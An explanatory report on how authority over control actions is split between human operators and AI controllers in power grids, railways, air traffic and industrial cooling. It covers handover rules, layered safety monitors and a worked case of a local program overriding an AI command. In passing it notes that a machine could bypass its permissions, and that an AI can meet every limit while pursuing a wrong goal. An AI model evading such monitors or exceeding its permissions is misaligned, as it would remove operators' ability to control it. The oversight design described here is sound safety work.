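The same reasoning works with simpler numbers. This example is constructed, and the figures do not come from any real grid. A line has failed, its neighbour is overloaded, and someone has to reroute the power before a relay disconnects the neighbour too. The AI chooses a wrong action in 2% of cases. An operator who answers in time is wrong in only 1%, but a late answer counts as a failure because the relay has already acted. The operator's failure rate is:

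Failure rate = share of late answers + (1 − share of late answers) × 1%

In a storm, with two minutes to answer and a screen full of alarms, 40% of answers would be late, compared with 0.5% on a calm day with 20 minutes to answer.

| | Storm | Calm day |
|---|---|---|
| Late answers | 40% | 0.5% |
| Operator's failure rate | 40% + 60% × 1% = 40.6% | 0.5% + 99.5% × 1% ≈ 1.5% |
| AI's failure rate | 2% | 2% |

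The operator should decide on a calm day and the AI in a storm, even though the storm doesn't change how well either one chooses, because more of the operator's answers come too late in a storm. An operator who makes half as many mistakes as the AI loses that advantage once more than about 1% of their answers are late.

The storm result holds even if the figures are far off. For the operator to do better, the AI would have to fail 20 times as often, or its mistakes would have to do 20 times as much harm as the operator's failures. The difference in harm is worth checking, since a late answer from the operator might lose one line while a bad switching sequence from the AI could black out a city. The calm-day result is much more sensitive to the figures. If the operator were wrong in 1.6% of cases instead of 1%, the AI should decide on calm days too.

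The example also assumes that the AI's 2% holds in a storm, when conditions may differ most from its training data, and that time pressure doesn't increase the operator's own errors. And it gives all the authority to either the operator or the AI. Suppose instead that the operator may decide until the last moment at which the AI could still act, and the AI acts only if the operator hasn't decided by then. The storm failure rate would then be 60% × 1% + 40% × 2%, or 1.4%, which is lower than either would achieve alone. Some combat aircraft have a system of this kind, which warns the pilot to pull up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond.

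Even this arrangement depends on the assumption that the cases that slow people down are no harder than average for the AI. If all of the AI's mistakes fell among those cases, the combined failure rate would be 0.6% + 2%, or 2.6%, and the company would have done better to let the AI handle the storm from the start.

A company that wants to use this reasoning has to measure how often its operators would be late. Sherry and Bashatah (2025) propose a way to do this in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*. They compare the time available before a hazard with the time a person needs to notice the problem and act, plus the time the equipment needs to respond. They simulate the procedure many times, since both durations vary, and count the runs that finish too late. They suggest that regulators accept a design only if fewer than 0.1% of runs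 finish too late.

On the calm day, the operator, at 0.5%, would fail to meet that limit but still outperform the AI. The limit concerns whether a design may rely on human intervention at all, so a company might have to give operators more time or better displays even where operators are the best choice available.

The measurements also have to come from people who aren't expecting trouble. American guidance for testing aircraft has long assumed a three-second reaction time, which Sherry and Bashatah trace to 1968. Unlike test pilots, pilots on an ordinary flight don't know which malfunction is coming, and today's more reliable automation gives them less reason to watch it closely.

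### Three modes for grids, railways and airspace

The European research project AI4REALNET is developing this approach for electricity, rail and air traffic, with companies such as TenneT, the Swiss and German railways and Portugal's air traffic service. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, set out its three modes:

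- In AI-assisted full human control, the AI gathers and combines information and may suggest decisions, but only the operator acts. GridOptions works in this mode.
- In joint decision-making, the operator and the AI can each observe, decide and act. They have to keep each other informed about who is doing what.
- In full AI-based control, the AI carries out simple functions that the operator can understand and combine. If something fails, the system falls back to less automation and the operator can intervene in detail.

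Leyli-abadi and colleagues reject any standard division of work because the right one varies with the industry and the situation. They also want companies to move slowly. GridOptions should first prove reliable, robust and explainable in its current mode.

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, show how the modes might work in practice. Grid operators would use the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect at 14:20 and rerouting the power takes six minutes, the last time to decide is 14:14. The constructed example needs this kind of cutoff. It differs for each remedy, so it may be too late for a slow remedy while a fast one is still available.

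On the railways, an AI could detect delays, reschedule trains and carry out the new plan while supervisors adjust its priorities. Alternatively, the AI and the dispatcher could both propose plans and check each other's. The railway can give the AI a good deal of authority because signalling is independent of the rescheduling system. A bad plan may strand passengers, but the signals still keep the trains apart. Power grids have protective relays, but these work by disconnecting equipment, which can worsen a shortage elsewhere.

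In air traffic control, supervisors decide when to split a busy region of airspace into smaller sectors or merge quiet ones, depending on traffic and available staff. An AI could recommend a new layout, introduce it once the supervisor consents, or introduce it without asking and let the supervisor revise it afterwards. A supervisor planning an hour or two ahead has time to consider a layout before consenting to it, but may have only minutes if a controller has just fallen ill.

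Mussi and colleagues worry that people whose only job is to watch will become tired and less attentive, and that their skills will fade. They suggest making the operator a "director" who gives AI agents their goals and instructions, and so has something to do before anything goes wrong. The idea is plausible but still needs testing with operators at work. According to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary of progress to September 2025 on the European Commission's CORDIS site, the project has defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, with simulated failures and cyberattacks. Simulator results can show whether an AI copes with a disturbance, but a company also needs to know how its own staff behave several hours into a night shift.

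### Matching oversight to the task

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, divide authority by type of work. They expect a company to use several modes at once or switch between them.

| Mode | Role of people | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | None in routine operation, though designers set safety limits and a fallback | Balancing load within milliseconds, stopping a cascade of failures |
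| Human-on-the-loop | Watch, interrupt, take over | Steady operation, predicting when equipment needs maintenance |
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service, reconfiguring the network |
| Human-in-command | Set goals, limits and the thresholds for escalation | Crises, disaster recovery, large-scale failures |

Their scheme is more realistic than a rule that ties human approval to risk alone. A cascading failure is among the most serious events on a grid, yet they would let machines stop it because people are too slow. Restoring power after a blackout is also risky, but the operator can usually wait a few minutes for a second opinion.

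Sharma and Pursiainen are less convincing on emergencies. For transport, they recommend supervision in routine operation and human approval or command in emergencies. This fits an emergency that lasts for hours and forces someone to choose which towns to serve first. For an emergency that lasts 20 seconds, the constructed example suggests the opposite, since the harm from late answers would outweigh the benefit of the operator's better judgment. They list response time among their criteria, but a company would have to split "emergency" into fast and slow cases before it could apply the table. Their main reason for keeping people in command is that AI may fail in situations nobody foresaw, but this argument depends on how well people perform in those situations.

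### What a safe handover needs

All of these schemes need a way to transfer control without leaving the system uncontrolled. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the two international standards bodies, defines terms for this process. A control point is any place where someone can control the system, such as a switch or a software function. Engagement means taking over a set of control points, disengagement means releasing them, and a transfer of control consists of both. The controller may be a person or another machine, so the same terms cover a handover from a learned controller to conventional automation.

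An AI system is controllable if it shows its state well enough for the controller to control it, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions. A system that can no longer receive or execute those instructions is in an "out of control state", even if it is running normally. ISO/IEC also counts any uncertain state as unsafe, so a company that followed this strictly could not treat an AI as safe merely because no alarm had sounded.

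When an AI that controls voltage in one region has to hand control to an operator, the operator first needs to know the present voltages, what the AI has just changed and which of its commands are still taking effect. The operator then has to take over every control point and confirm each takeover. If the AI releases a transformer before the operator takes it over, nobody controls it, and if the operator takes it over before the AI releases it, their commands may conflict. The system therefore has to treat release and takeover as one operation that either happens completely or leaves the AI in control.

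A transfer also takes time, effort and sometimes energy, and ISO/IEC advises designers to estimate how much it will take and to test the transfer itself. It warns that either side may be uncertain during a handover, and that some side effects are irreversible. For example, if a factory loses a batch of chemicals during a power cut, reconnecting the line will not recover it. Complete testing is particularly hard with deep learning, because developers cannot list in advance every state the system might enter, so tests of the handover will miss some of them.

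### Two parties at the controls

Shifting authority can leave the operator and the machine operating on different assumptions about who is in charge or what the goal is, a danger that fixed authority largely avoids. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg after its crew meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but the computer followed a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute, which was much steeper. In 1994, an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya after a pilot accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing and then tried to land anyway. The harder he pushed the nose down, the more the autopilot acted to raise it.

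Adaptive automation could make such confusion more common, because its rules may shift control in one condition but not in another that looks almost the same to the operator. Very short cycles also disrupted performance in an experiment that switched a tracking task between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds.

Supporters propose design measures in response. The screen should always show who controls each function and why control last shifted. The threshold for giving control to the AI should differ from the threshold for returning it, so that control doesn't switch back and forth when a reading is close to the limit. Operators can also tell the computer what they plan to do, which improves mutual understanding but adds work. These measures should help, though the crew at Strasbourg had the information on their displays and still missed it.

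A machine may also hand over control at the worst moment, because the conditions it cannot handle are often ones a person could not handle either. In 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night in a storm when ice intermittently blocked its airspeed sensors. The readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand while error messages streamed in, and the aircraft crashed. Few people would choose to take control in those conditions, though how often such handovers fail has to be measured.

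A learned controller can hand over first to simple automation, which holds the system steady while the operator works out what has happened. It can also hand over earlier. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a power-grid design in which the AI raises an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. This fails when the AI is confident but wrong, so the trigger should also include a signal the AI doesn't compute, such as the voltage from a separate meter.

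Defenders of human approval have a more basic objection, that a person no longer has final authority if the machine can take control on its own judgment. The Convention on Road Traffic, for instance, requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". They also have a practical objection, that an operator who knows the computer may seize control by mistake has to watch the computer as well as the grid.

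Inagaki and Sheridan accept that letting a machine shift authority to itself breaks the rule that people keep final authority, but argue that the rule is too broad. If a person has no time to act, having final authority doesn't improve safety, and it may be unfair to blame them just because they held it. Soft protection, which lets the person overrule the machine, can preserve part of the rule. The argument seems right for very fast decisions, but it doesn't justify a company taking slower decisions away from people who have time to make them.

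Japanese regulators raised a related concern about automatic emergency braking: drivers might stop paying attention if the car always saved them. Carmakers therefore offered it as a way to reduce collision damage rather than to avoid collisions. Inagaki doubts that drivers would rely on it that much, because it acts for only a few seconds in rare emergencies, and drivers gain little by ignoring the road for those seconds. Relying on automation that runs all day, however, frees time for other work. By this reasoning, a company should worry less about an AI that steps in twice a year than about one that handles most of the routine switching.

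### Settling the rules before the shift

An operator can't negotiate the division of authority during a storm, so the infrastructure company has to define it beforehand for each function. For the overloaded line in the constructed example, the entry might look like this:

| What to specify | Constructed entry |
|---|---|
| Who normally decides | The operator |
| When authority moves to the AI | One minute before the last time to decide, if the operator has not chosen a remedy |
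| What the AI may do | Open either of two named couplers, and nothing else |
| Whether the operator can overrule it | Yes, until the command reaches the coupler |
| When authority returns | After the line has stayed below 90% of its limit for ten minutes and the operator has confirmed the takeover |
| What happens if the AI fails | It releases the couplers, an alarm sounds, and the relays protect the line as before |

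Each entry needs evidence. The one-minute margin should come from timed exercises with ordinary operators, including tired ones. The choice of couplers should come from studies of what happens if the AI opens one at the wrong time. The company also has to decide who may change the entries. If a manager can lengthen the AI's margin from one minute to ten because operators seem slow, the operator loses nine minutes of authority without anyone in the control room agreeing to it.

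## The case for letting AI act within limits set by people

Rules for shifting authority between the operator and the AI are worth having only if the operator sometimes judges better than the AI. Supporters of AI-centred control doubt that this is true for much of a control room's routine work.

Supporters' most familiar reason is speed, but relays and governors already make most of the fastest decisions without AI. More often, decisions come too frequently for people or depend on too many things at once. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. None of these adjustments was especially urgent. At Google's data centres, the problem is complexity. Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre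 cooling and industrial control* that the AI that cools them has billions of possible actions to choose from.

When an AI compares thousands of combinations of settings, an operator can't repeat the comparison before approving the result. The operator can check that each setting looks reasonable, but a program can do that every time without tiring. Supporters therefore argue that requiring approval delays the action and adds hardly any judgement. The argument is weakest where the operator knows something the computer doesn't, such as that a repair crew is working on a pump. Supporters reply that the operator should enter such knowledge beforehand, as a limit on what the AI may do, instead of hoping to catch a bad proposal later.

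### Swissgrid's Optimizer

Swissgrid has applied this reasoning to a national grid. To balance the grid, the company activates control energy by paying suppliers to feed in more or less electricity. Swissgrid's *Optimizer Autopilot* explains that the company uses the slower, manual reserve first and keeps the automatic reserve for critical situations. The operator therefore has to predict an imbalance early enough for the slower reserve to help. Overestimating the imbalance wastes money, and underestimating it uses up reserve that the grid may need in an emergency. Operators had all the data, but on a busy day they had little time to analyse it.

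The Optimizer grew out of several master's theses and at first only gave advice. Steiner reports that the operators were sceptical and asked why a machine should suddenly be better at something they had done for decades. They hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help, and use went up. The teams then agreed to try full automation to make the usage rate as high as possible. Between January and May 2025 they turned the tool into an autopilot and put it into live operation.

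This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of AI-centred control, because if interns could help carry out the tool's advice, the human step probably added more labour than judgement. But people may also follow a bad tool, so a high usage rate does not show that the advice is good. Steiner's account, written for Swissgrid's own website, does not compare the tool's choices with those of experienced operators.

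Swissgrid's *Applied AI and data* describes the Optimizer's machine-learning models, which forecast how much control energy the grid will need. The tool then selects the cheapest offers, which looks like a conventional optimisation problem. An engineer can verify that it did this correctly, but the only real test of the forecast is to compare it with what happened.

It is less clear how much the autopilot may do alone. Steiner writes that it decides which control energy the grid needs and activates it fully automatically, while Swissgrid's *Annual Report 2025* describes a tool that makes recommendations. In its announcement of the year's results, Swissgrid (2026) says that the software activates the best product automatically "up to a certain threshold", which it doesn't specify. These accounts are consistent if the AI handles smaller amounts alone and an operator decides on larger ones.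 The arrangement would then be hybrid, with AI-centred control below the threshold. The operators now watch the overall state of the grid and regularly check and categorise the autopilot's results.

Swissgrid estimates that its AI, the Optimizer, saved about 20 million euros in 2025. The company spent 177.3 million francs on control energy that year, so the saving is roughly a tenth of what it would otherwise have paid. Its total procurement costs, excluding some special items, fell much further, from 684.5 million to 462.6 million francs. Swissgrid credits this mainly to better procurement and the Optimizer, but by its own estimate the Optimizer accounts for less than a tenth of the fall. According to the annual report, the grid also ran more smoothly than the year before and solar forecasts improved. Swissgrid (2026) mentions a price limit for control energy that the Swiss regulator had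 recommended. In announcing the savings, Swissgrid didn't explain how it worked out what it would have paid without the Optimizer.

In its public accounts of the tool, Swissgrid doesn't report the forecast error, the number of wrong activations or how often operators overruled the autopilot. It probably has some of these figures, because its job advertisement *ML & Optimization Engineer* (2026) asks for someone to track the "real-world gains and losses" that part of the autopilot produces.

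### Cooling Google's data centres

Google went from AI advice to direct AI control several years earlier. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that recommended settings for the cooling equipment. Operators vetted the recommendations, carried them out and learned from them, for instance that spreading the cooling over more machines was better. But they told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could have the savings without the manual work.

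By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and sent the action it chose to the site. Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below the historical level when direct control began, and about 30% below it nine months later. The AI had learned to save energy by using cold winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which surprised an operator who had long worked with it.

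Other researchers have questioned how much these figures prove. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that Lazic and colleagues criticised the 40% claim in 2018 for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Lazic's team documented a 17.9% cost reduction at Google's data centres with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the plant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score, although the system's developers call it that. The label matters little to the question of who decides, because a computer chose the settings and sent them to the equipment in either case.

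In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) later adapted the data-centre method to a university campus and to a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Working with Trane, which supplies building controls, they alternated daily between the AI and Trane's rule-based controller to compare them in similar weather. The AI used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the other building. These savings are well below Google's 30%, but they come from a fairer comparison. Ordinary buildings are also harder to cool efficiently because the number of people in them keeps changing.

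In July 2022 DeepMind's algorithms were still adjusting the cooling in Google's data centres, and Google had begun to offer a similar service to its cloud customers, according to The Star's *Can AI clean up one of the dirtiest corners* (2022). Jim Gao had left to found a company that sells similar AI control to industry, according to Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise*. Savings at other sites vary widely. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) cites 3% at full load and 5.5% at part load in a tropical data centre, while *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites 14 to 21% in another. Uptime Institute warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another company would save.

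### Two valves at Yokkaichi

The plant at Yokkaichi makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by distilling it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators had to keep the liquid in a distillation column at a steady level and save steam by using as much waste heat as possible. The plant's conventional controls couldn't do both. The most common kind, PID control, corrects an output according to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. Rain or a sudden change in temperature could upset the column, so the operators ended up moving the valves by hand.

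In August 2020 the plant's owner, then part of the chemical company JSR and now called ENEOS Materials, began a trial with Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems. Yokogawa (2022) reports that a controller trained by reinforcement learning ran the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Control Global, operators never had to take over during that time and the plant made no substandard product. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for about a year, through seasonal temperature differences of about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that the plant had formally adopted the controller, which used 40% less steam than manual control. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

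The operators could stop the AI and return to the ordinary controls at any time, but during the first 35 days several of them telephoned a manager to ask whether they were allowed to stop it. The AI was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. They later became comfortable with it, but the calls suggest that a stop button gives operators less control than it seems to if they feel they need permission to use it.

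### From simulator to live control

Yokogawa and the plant's staff gave the controller authority in stages. They built a simulator of the column, trained the controller on it, and then checked what it would have done with past data, including data from times when something had gone wrong. Next they ran it on live readings and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. For six months operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. If the controller's behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team trained it again.

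Luo and colleagues trained their AI on the buildings' own records instead of in a simulator. A month of operation gave them about 10,000 examples, and they retrained the AI every day on all the data collected so far. This saves the work of modelling each building, but the old records contain only the kinds of action that the old controller took. To learn about other kinds, the AI occasionally tries actions in the real building whose effects it is less sure of. An experiment that leaves a shop too warm is tolerable, but a company that runs a grid or a chemical plant might reasonably forbid such experiments outside a simulator.

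Once the AI is in charge, several layers separate its choice from the equipment:

1. People set a permitted range for every output, and the AI can't choose a value outside it.
2. The AI discards any action that it predicts will break a limit elsewhere in the system, or about which it is too uncertain.
3. A separate program at the site checks the command against its own rules.
4. The plant's existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown keep working as they did before. (An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold.)
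5. If a limit is broken, the connection fails or an operator steps in, control returns to the old rules.

These layers should work better than lowering the AI's score whenever it does something unsafe, since a high enough reward elsewhere can outweigh a penalty. Some evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), which describes a cooling controller that first learned to imitate existing practice and then had its unsafe actions corrected before they took effect. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than one that relied on penalties. Luo and colleagues also had a practical reason to avoid penalties, because they found it very hard to get people to put a number on how bad a violation would be.

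### One action, and one that the monitor rejects

This example uses a slightly simplified version of Luo and colleagues' selection rule, with an invented scenario and numbers. A data centre's managers want the air entering the servers to stay at or below 27 °C, and they let the AI set the chilled water temperature from 6 to 12 °C. Warmer water saves energy but cools the servers less.

The AI consists of several neural networks trained separately, so every prediction comes with a spread that shows how much the networks disagree. An action stays in the running only if:

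Predicted peak temperature + α × spread ≤ limit

The number α expresses caution, and here it is 2. The AI compares three candidates:

| Chilled water | Predicted power | Predicted peak air temperature | Peak + 2 × spread | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | 430 kW | 25.0 °C, spread 0.1 | 25.2 °C | Allowed |
| 10 °C | 400 kW | 25.8 °C, spread 0.3 | 26.4 °C | Allowed and chosen |
| 11.5 °C | 370 kW | 26.5 °C, spread 0.4 | 27.3 °C | Discarded |

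Water at 13 °C would save even more energy, but it is outside the permitted range, so it is not among the AI's options. Of the two actions left, 10 °C uses less power. The command goes to the site, where the local program limits changes in water temperature to 1 °C in five minutes. The water is at 9.5 °C, so the command passes and the chiller gets its new target.

If α had been 1, water at 11.5 °C would have scored 26.9 °C, passed the test and been chosen. Whoever sets α therefore decides how close to the limit the servers run. An operator who sees only the final command wouldn't know that anyone had made this decision.

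An hour later, one of the AI's sensors sticks and keeps reporting cool air while the servers warm up. The AI therefore predicts a safe peak temperature and sends a command for water at 11 °C. Its own filter passes the command because the filter uses the same reading. The local program has a separate thermometer, which shows 26.7 °C, and a rule against warmer water when the air is above 26.5 °C. It rejects the command and keeps the water at 10 °C. When the air reaches 27 °C, the program disconnects the AI, the old rules increase the cooling and an alarm alerts the operator.

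After that, the old rules have to run the plant from whatever state the AI left it in. Google's system makes the transfer gradual to avoid sudden changes.

Luo and colleagues designed their filter to respect the limits as long as its predictions are correct, so it does not guarantee that the limits will hold. They note that small violations were acceptable in their buildings. But a relay may disconnect a power line after even a brief overload, so a grid company would need wider margins and a faster monitor.

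### Where AI acts and where it only advises

Much of the automation in infrastructure does not use machine learning. Leyli-abadi and colleagues explain that railway traffic management systems, for example, mostly rely on operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and allocation. An engineer specifies the goal and the constraints, and the computer searches for a good plan. Researchers are now exploring learned programs that reschedule and reroute trains, but in simulators such as Flatland. A railway with automatic rescheduling may therefore offer little evidence about learned controllers.

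In telecommunications, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes an AI that has learned to manage the temperature around equipment at sites of the Canadian company TELUS, where cooling takes about 40% of the energy. The AI does not control the network traffic. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes a broader system, so far only a design, in which AI agents would coordinate data centres, optical networks and energy supply. They would test their actions on a simulated copy and carry them out within set policies.

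Some developers give AI no power to act. GridCompanion, an assistant for grid operators that VDE (2026) describes, runs a language model on the grid company's own computers. Its connection to the company's existing software is read-only, so it can collect and organise information but can't send a command. This limit is stricter than any filter, and it suits language models because their mistakes are hard to predict.

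Researchers have described few learned controllers in live use in process plants and factories. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds very few studies of real-world deployment, one of them at a research factory. Companies don't publish everything they do, so more may be in use, but most of the published evidence on learned control of industrial energy systems comes from simulation.

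### How far the successes reach

Critics point out that the successful cases are narrow. Controlling two valves, running a cooling plant and buying balancing energy all have goals that are easy to measure, and people usually have time to correct a mistake. Sakura would agree about the valves. ENEOS Materials picked a process that still needed frequent human action, and kept conventional controls wherever they worked. Supporters can add that a company doesn't have to hand over the whole plant to benefit. This is a good defence of those projects, but it also means we can learn little from them about switching the main lines of a grid, where one wrong action can set off a cascade. CISA and ASD's ACSC also urge caution about this kind of active control.

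Narrow systems also tend to grow. Swissgrid is turning the Optimizer into a family of modules, each with an engineer responsible for it, and its job advertisement describes the modules as interdependent. If one module's forecast feeds another's purchases, a small error in the first could become a large one in the second. This could happen even if each module had a good record, so the company would have to test them together.

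Swissgrid has described its own success, and Yokogawa sells the controller it praises and sponsored Control Global's article, so these accounts aren't independent. They also don't always agree in detail. In 2023 Yokogawa announced that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, but it later reported that a new version started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both statements may be true if they refer to different shutdowns or use "same" differently, but an outsider can't tell how much retraining the controller needed.

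Supporters can reply that four years of continuous use are hard to explain if the controller doesn't work, since the plant's managers would have lost money and could have switched it off. This argument is persuasive for Yokkaichi but weaker for the technology in general, because companies rarely announce the trials they abandoned. A daily comparison like the one Luo and colleagues made is better evidence than a press release or a long record of use, and other companies could do the same where the old controller is still in place.

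The limits can be wrong. People usually set them from experience with the plant as it used to be, and a limit that was cautious five years ago may now be too loose or needlessly tight. Conditions can change quickly, as in Switzerland, where about 310,000 solar plants now feed into the grid and a new pricing mechanism has applied since January 2026 to reduce the need for control energy. If the mechanism works, companies will behave differently than they did in the data used to train the forecasts. Frequent retraining may bring the forecasts up to date, but it doesn't test whether the threshold for automatic activation is still sensible. Unreviewed limits also worsen the wider problem of how AI performs in conditions it wasn't trained on.

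Setting the limits too narrowly costs money. Google at first confined its AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in return for safety. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured. Starting narrow and widening later seems right, provided that someone has to justify each step. A long period without accidents inside narrow limits is weak evidence about what will happen outside them.

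An AI can also stay within every limit while pursuing the wrong goal. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the Yokkaichi controller with Yokogawa, calls the design of the score the key to reinforcement learning. The Optimizer always selects the cheapest offers. If the cheapest offers one evening all came from power stations behind the same line, each purchase would be within its limits, but together they would leave the grid's balance dependent on that line. An experienced operator might notice this and pay a little more to spread the risk. The company can add a rule against relying on one line, but only after somebody has thought of the problem.

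### What people still decide

Under AI-centred control, people make fewer decisions, and each one has a wider effect. They decide what the AI should achieve and how much safety margin to give up for a lower bill. They set the ranges and thresholds, choose what the monitor measures and decide whether the AI may experiment. They decide when to suspend the AI, for example before a storm or during work on the network. Suspending it may be the only one of these decisions that the operator on shift makes, so a company should state plainly that the operator can do this without first phoning a manager.

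If an infrastructure company doesn't approve each of the AI's actions, it should be able to show why the arrangement is safe. It should compare the AI with the previous controller under similar conditions, on the worst days as well as average ones. For every limit, it should record the reason, who approved it and when it was last reviewed. It should test the monitor with false sensor readings, and test the fallback from the difficult states in which the AI might leave the system. It should also test separately whether staff could then run the system by hand.

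The company also needs a record of what the layers did. If a monitor that rejected one command a month starts rejecting ten a day, the plant or the AI has changed, even if every rejection was correct and nobody noticed any harm. A monitor that never rejects anything is harder to interpret, because the AI may be very good or the limits may be too loose. For the Optimizer, a regulator could begin by asking for the threshold, the forecast errors and the number of times operators have overruled it.

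## The case that authority moves to designers, vendors and managers

Swissgrid's Optimizer acts alone below a set threshold, and whoever set that threshold probably has more influence over an ordinary purchase of reserve than the operator on shift. Some critics think the same is true of many other control-room decisions, whichever arrangement the company says it uses. In their view, authority moves from operators to other people rather than to the machine. These people write the AI's objective, choose its training data, set its limits, ship its updates and decide how many operators work each shift.

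### Decisions made earlier and somewhere else

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT who has also built undersea robots, gave the basic argument in a 2015 talk on his book *Our Robots, Ourselves*. Programmers put human intentions and a view of how the world works into software that runs later. What looks like a machine's decision may therefore be one a person made at another time and place. Mindell thinks it is more useful to ask which people are involved, where they are and when they act than to ask whether a system is autonomous.

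One of his examples is James Kinsey, an engineer who wanted undersea robots to find hot vents on the ocean floor by following faint traces in the water. Kinsey realized that whatever he programmed into the robot was an assumption about the ocean, which might be wrong at a new site where people could see more. Also, if the robot suddenly headed south-west, the people on the ship couldn't tell whether it had broken down or was following its program.

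Training data can contain assumptions in the same way. If an engineer removes the hours around a blackout from a grid controller's training data because the readings look abnormal, that engineer helps decide what the controller will do in the next emergency, perhaps without realising it. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Mindell worries that engineers are building human perspectives into technology in ways their students can't see.

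Mindell also finds that systems tend to become less autonomous when they leave the laboratory. The engineers of the Apollo computer first imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the moon and one to come home, but the astronauts got a rich set of controls. The US Air Force first envisaged its Predator drones as fully autonomous, but they needed hundreds of people. These examples support Mindell's claim that people remain involved. They are weaker evidence about vendors, because NASA and the Air Force could give orders to most of the people concerned, while a water company that buys a trained model may never meet the people who chose its data.

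Annett and Giordano (2026) argue similarly in *Losing the Loop* that as machines become more autonomous in military command, human judgment moves into system design and policy. Even where a person still makes the decision, the software has already narrowed the options. They cite early AI tools for military intelligence as evidence but give no figures, so the size of this effect is unclear.

### Why one scale of autonomy misleads

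If authority can move to people outside the control room, a scale that runs from the operator to the machine will miss the move. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, have a further objection to such scales, which is that "autonomy" mixes two different things. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help. Self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. A machine can have much of one and little of the other:

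| | Little freedom to act | Much freedom to act |
|---|---|---|
| **Little ability to manage alone** | The machine is a burden to its operators | People trust it too much |
| **Much ability to manage alone** | People make too little use of it | People may not understand what it is doing |

The early Mars rovers had abilities that NASA hardly used, because failure would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed the rovers in detail. A grid company makes the opposite mistake if it lets a voltage controller run a whole region after training it only on data from calm weather. In both cases, people decide how much freedom the machine has. Bradshaw and colleagues insist that only people can delegate authority to a machine and only people answer for the consequences.

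In 2012, a task force of the US Defense Science Board advised the Department of Defense to stop debating levels of autonomy, because the division of work between people and machines may differ for each function within a mission. The task force attributed part of the problem to misreadings of Sheridan's scale, so its criticism is mainly of how people have used the scale.

In their 2013 article, Bradshaw and colleagues expected even the best machines to remain limited in generality for the foreseeable future. General-purpose AI has since made that prediction outdated. Their point about delegation doesn't depend on that prediction, because a more capable machine still has only the permissions somebody gave it, unless it bypasses them.

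### One overloaded line

The critics' claim is easier to test on a single action, as in this constructed example. A power line is carrying more than its limit. Disconnecting a second line that feeds into it would shift power to other routes and end the overload, but two lines would then be close to their limits if anything else failed. The alternative is to pay power stations to change their output, which costs more but leaves no line close to its limit.

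The control-room software ranks the two remedies by a score, and the lower score wins:

Score = cost + penalty × number of lines left close to their limits after one more failure

Opening the line costs €500, and paying the power stations costs €9,000. Somebody typed in the penalty figure when the company set up the software.

| Penalty per line | Score for opening the line | Score for paying power stations | Software's choice |
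|---|---|---|---|
| €3,000 | €500 + 2 × €3,000 = €6,500 | €9,000 | Open the line |
| €5,000 | €500 + 2 × €5,000 = €10,500 | €9,000 | Pay power stations |

The choice changes at a penalty of €4,250. Someone may have set the penalty years ago, with no particular line in mind, but it still determines what the software does or recommends today. The next table shows who determines the action under each arrangement, though real companies will differ in the details.

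| | Human-in-the-loop | Hybrid | AI-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Managers, and the vendor's engineers who turn it into a formula | The same people | The same people |
| Who generates the options? | The vendor's software, though the operator can think of another | The vendor's software, and the operator if there is time | The vendor's software, from actions that company engineers permit |
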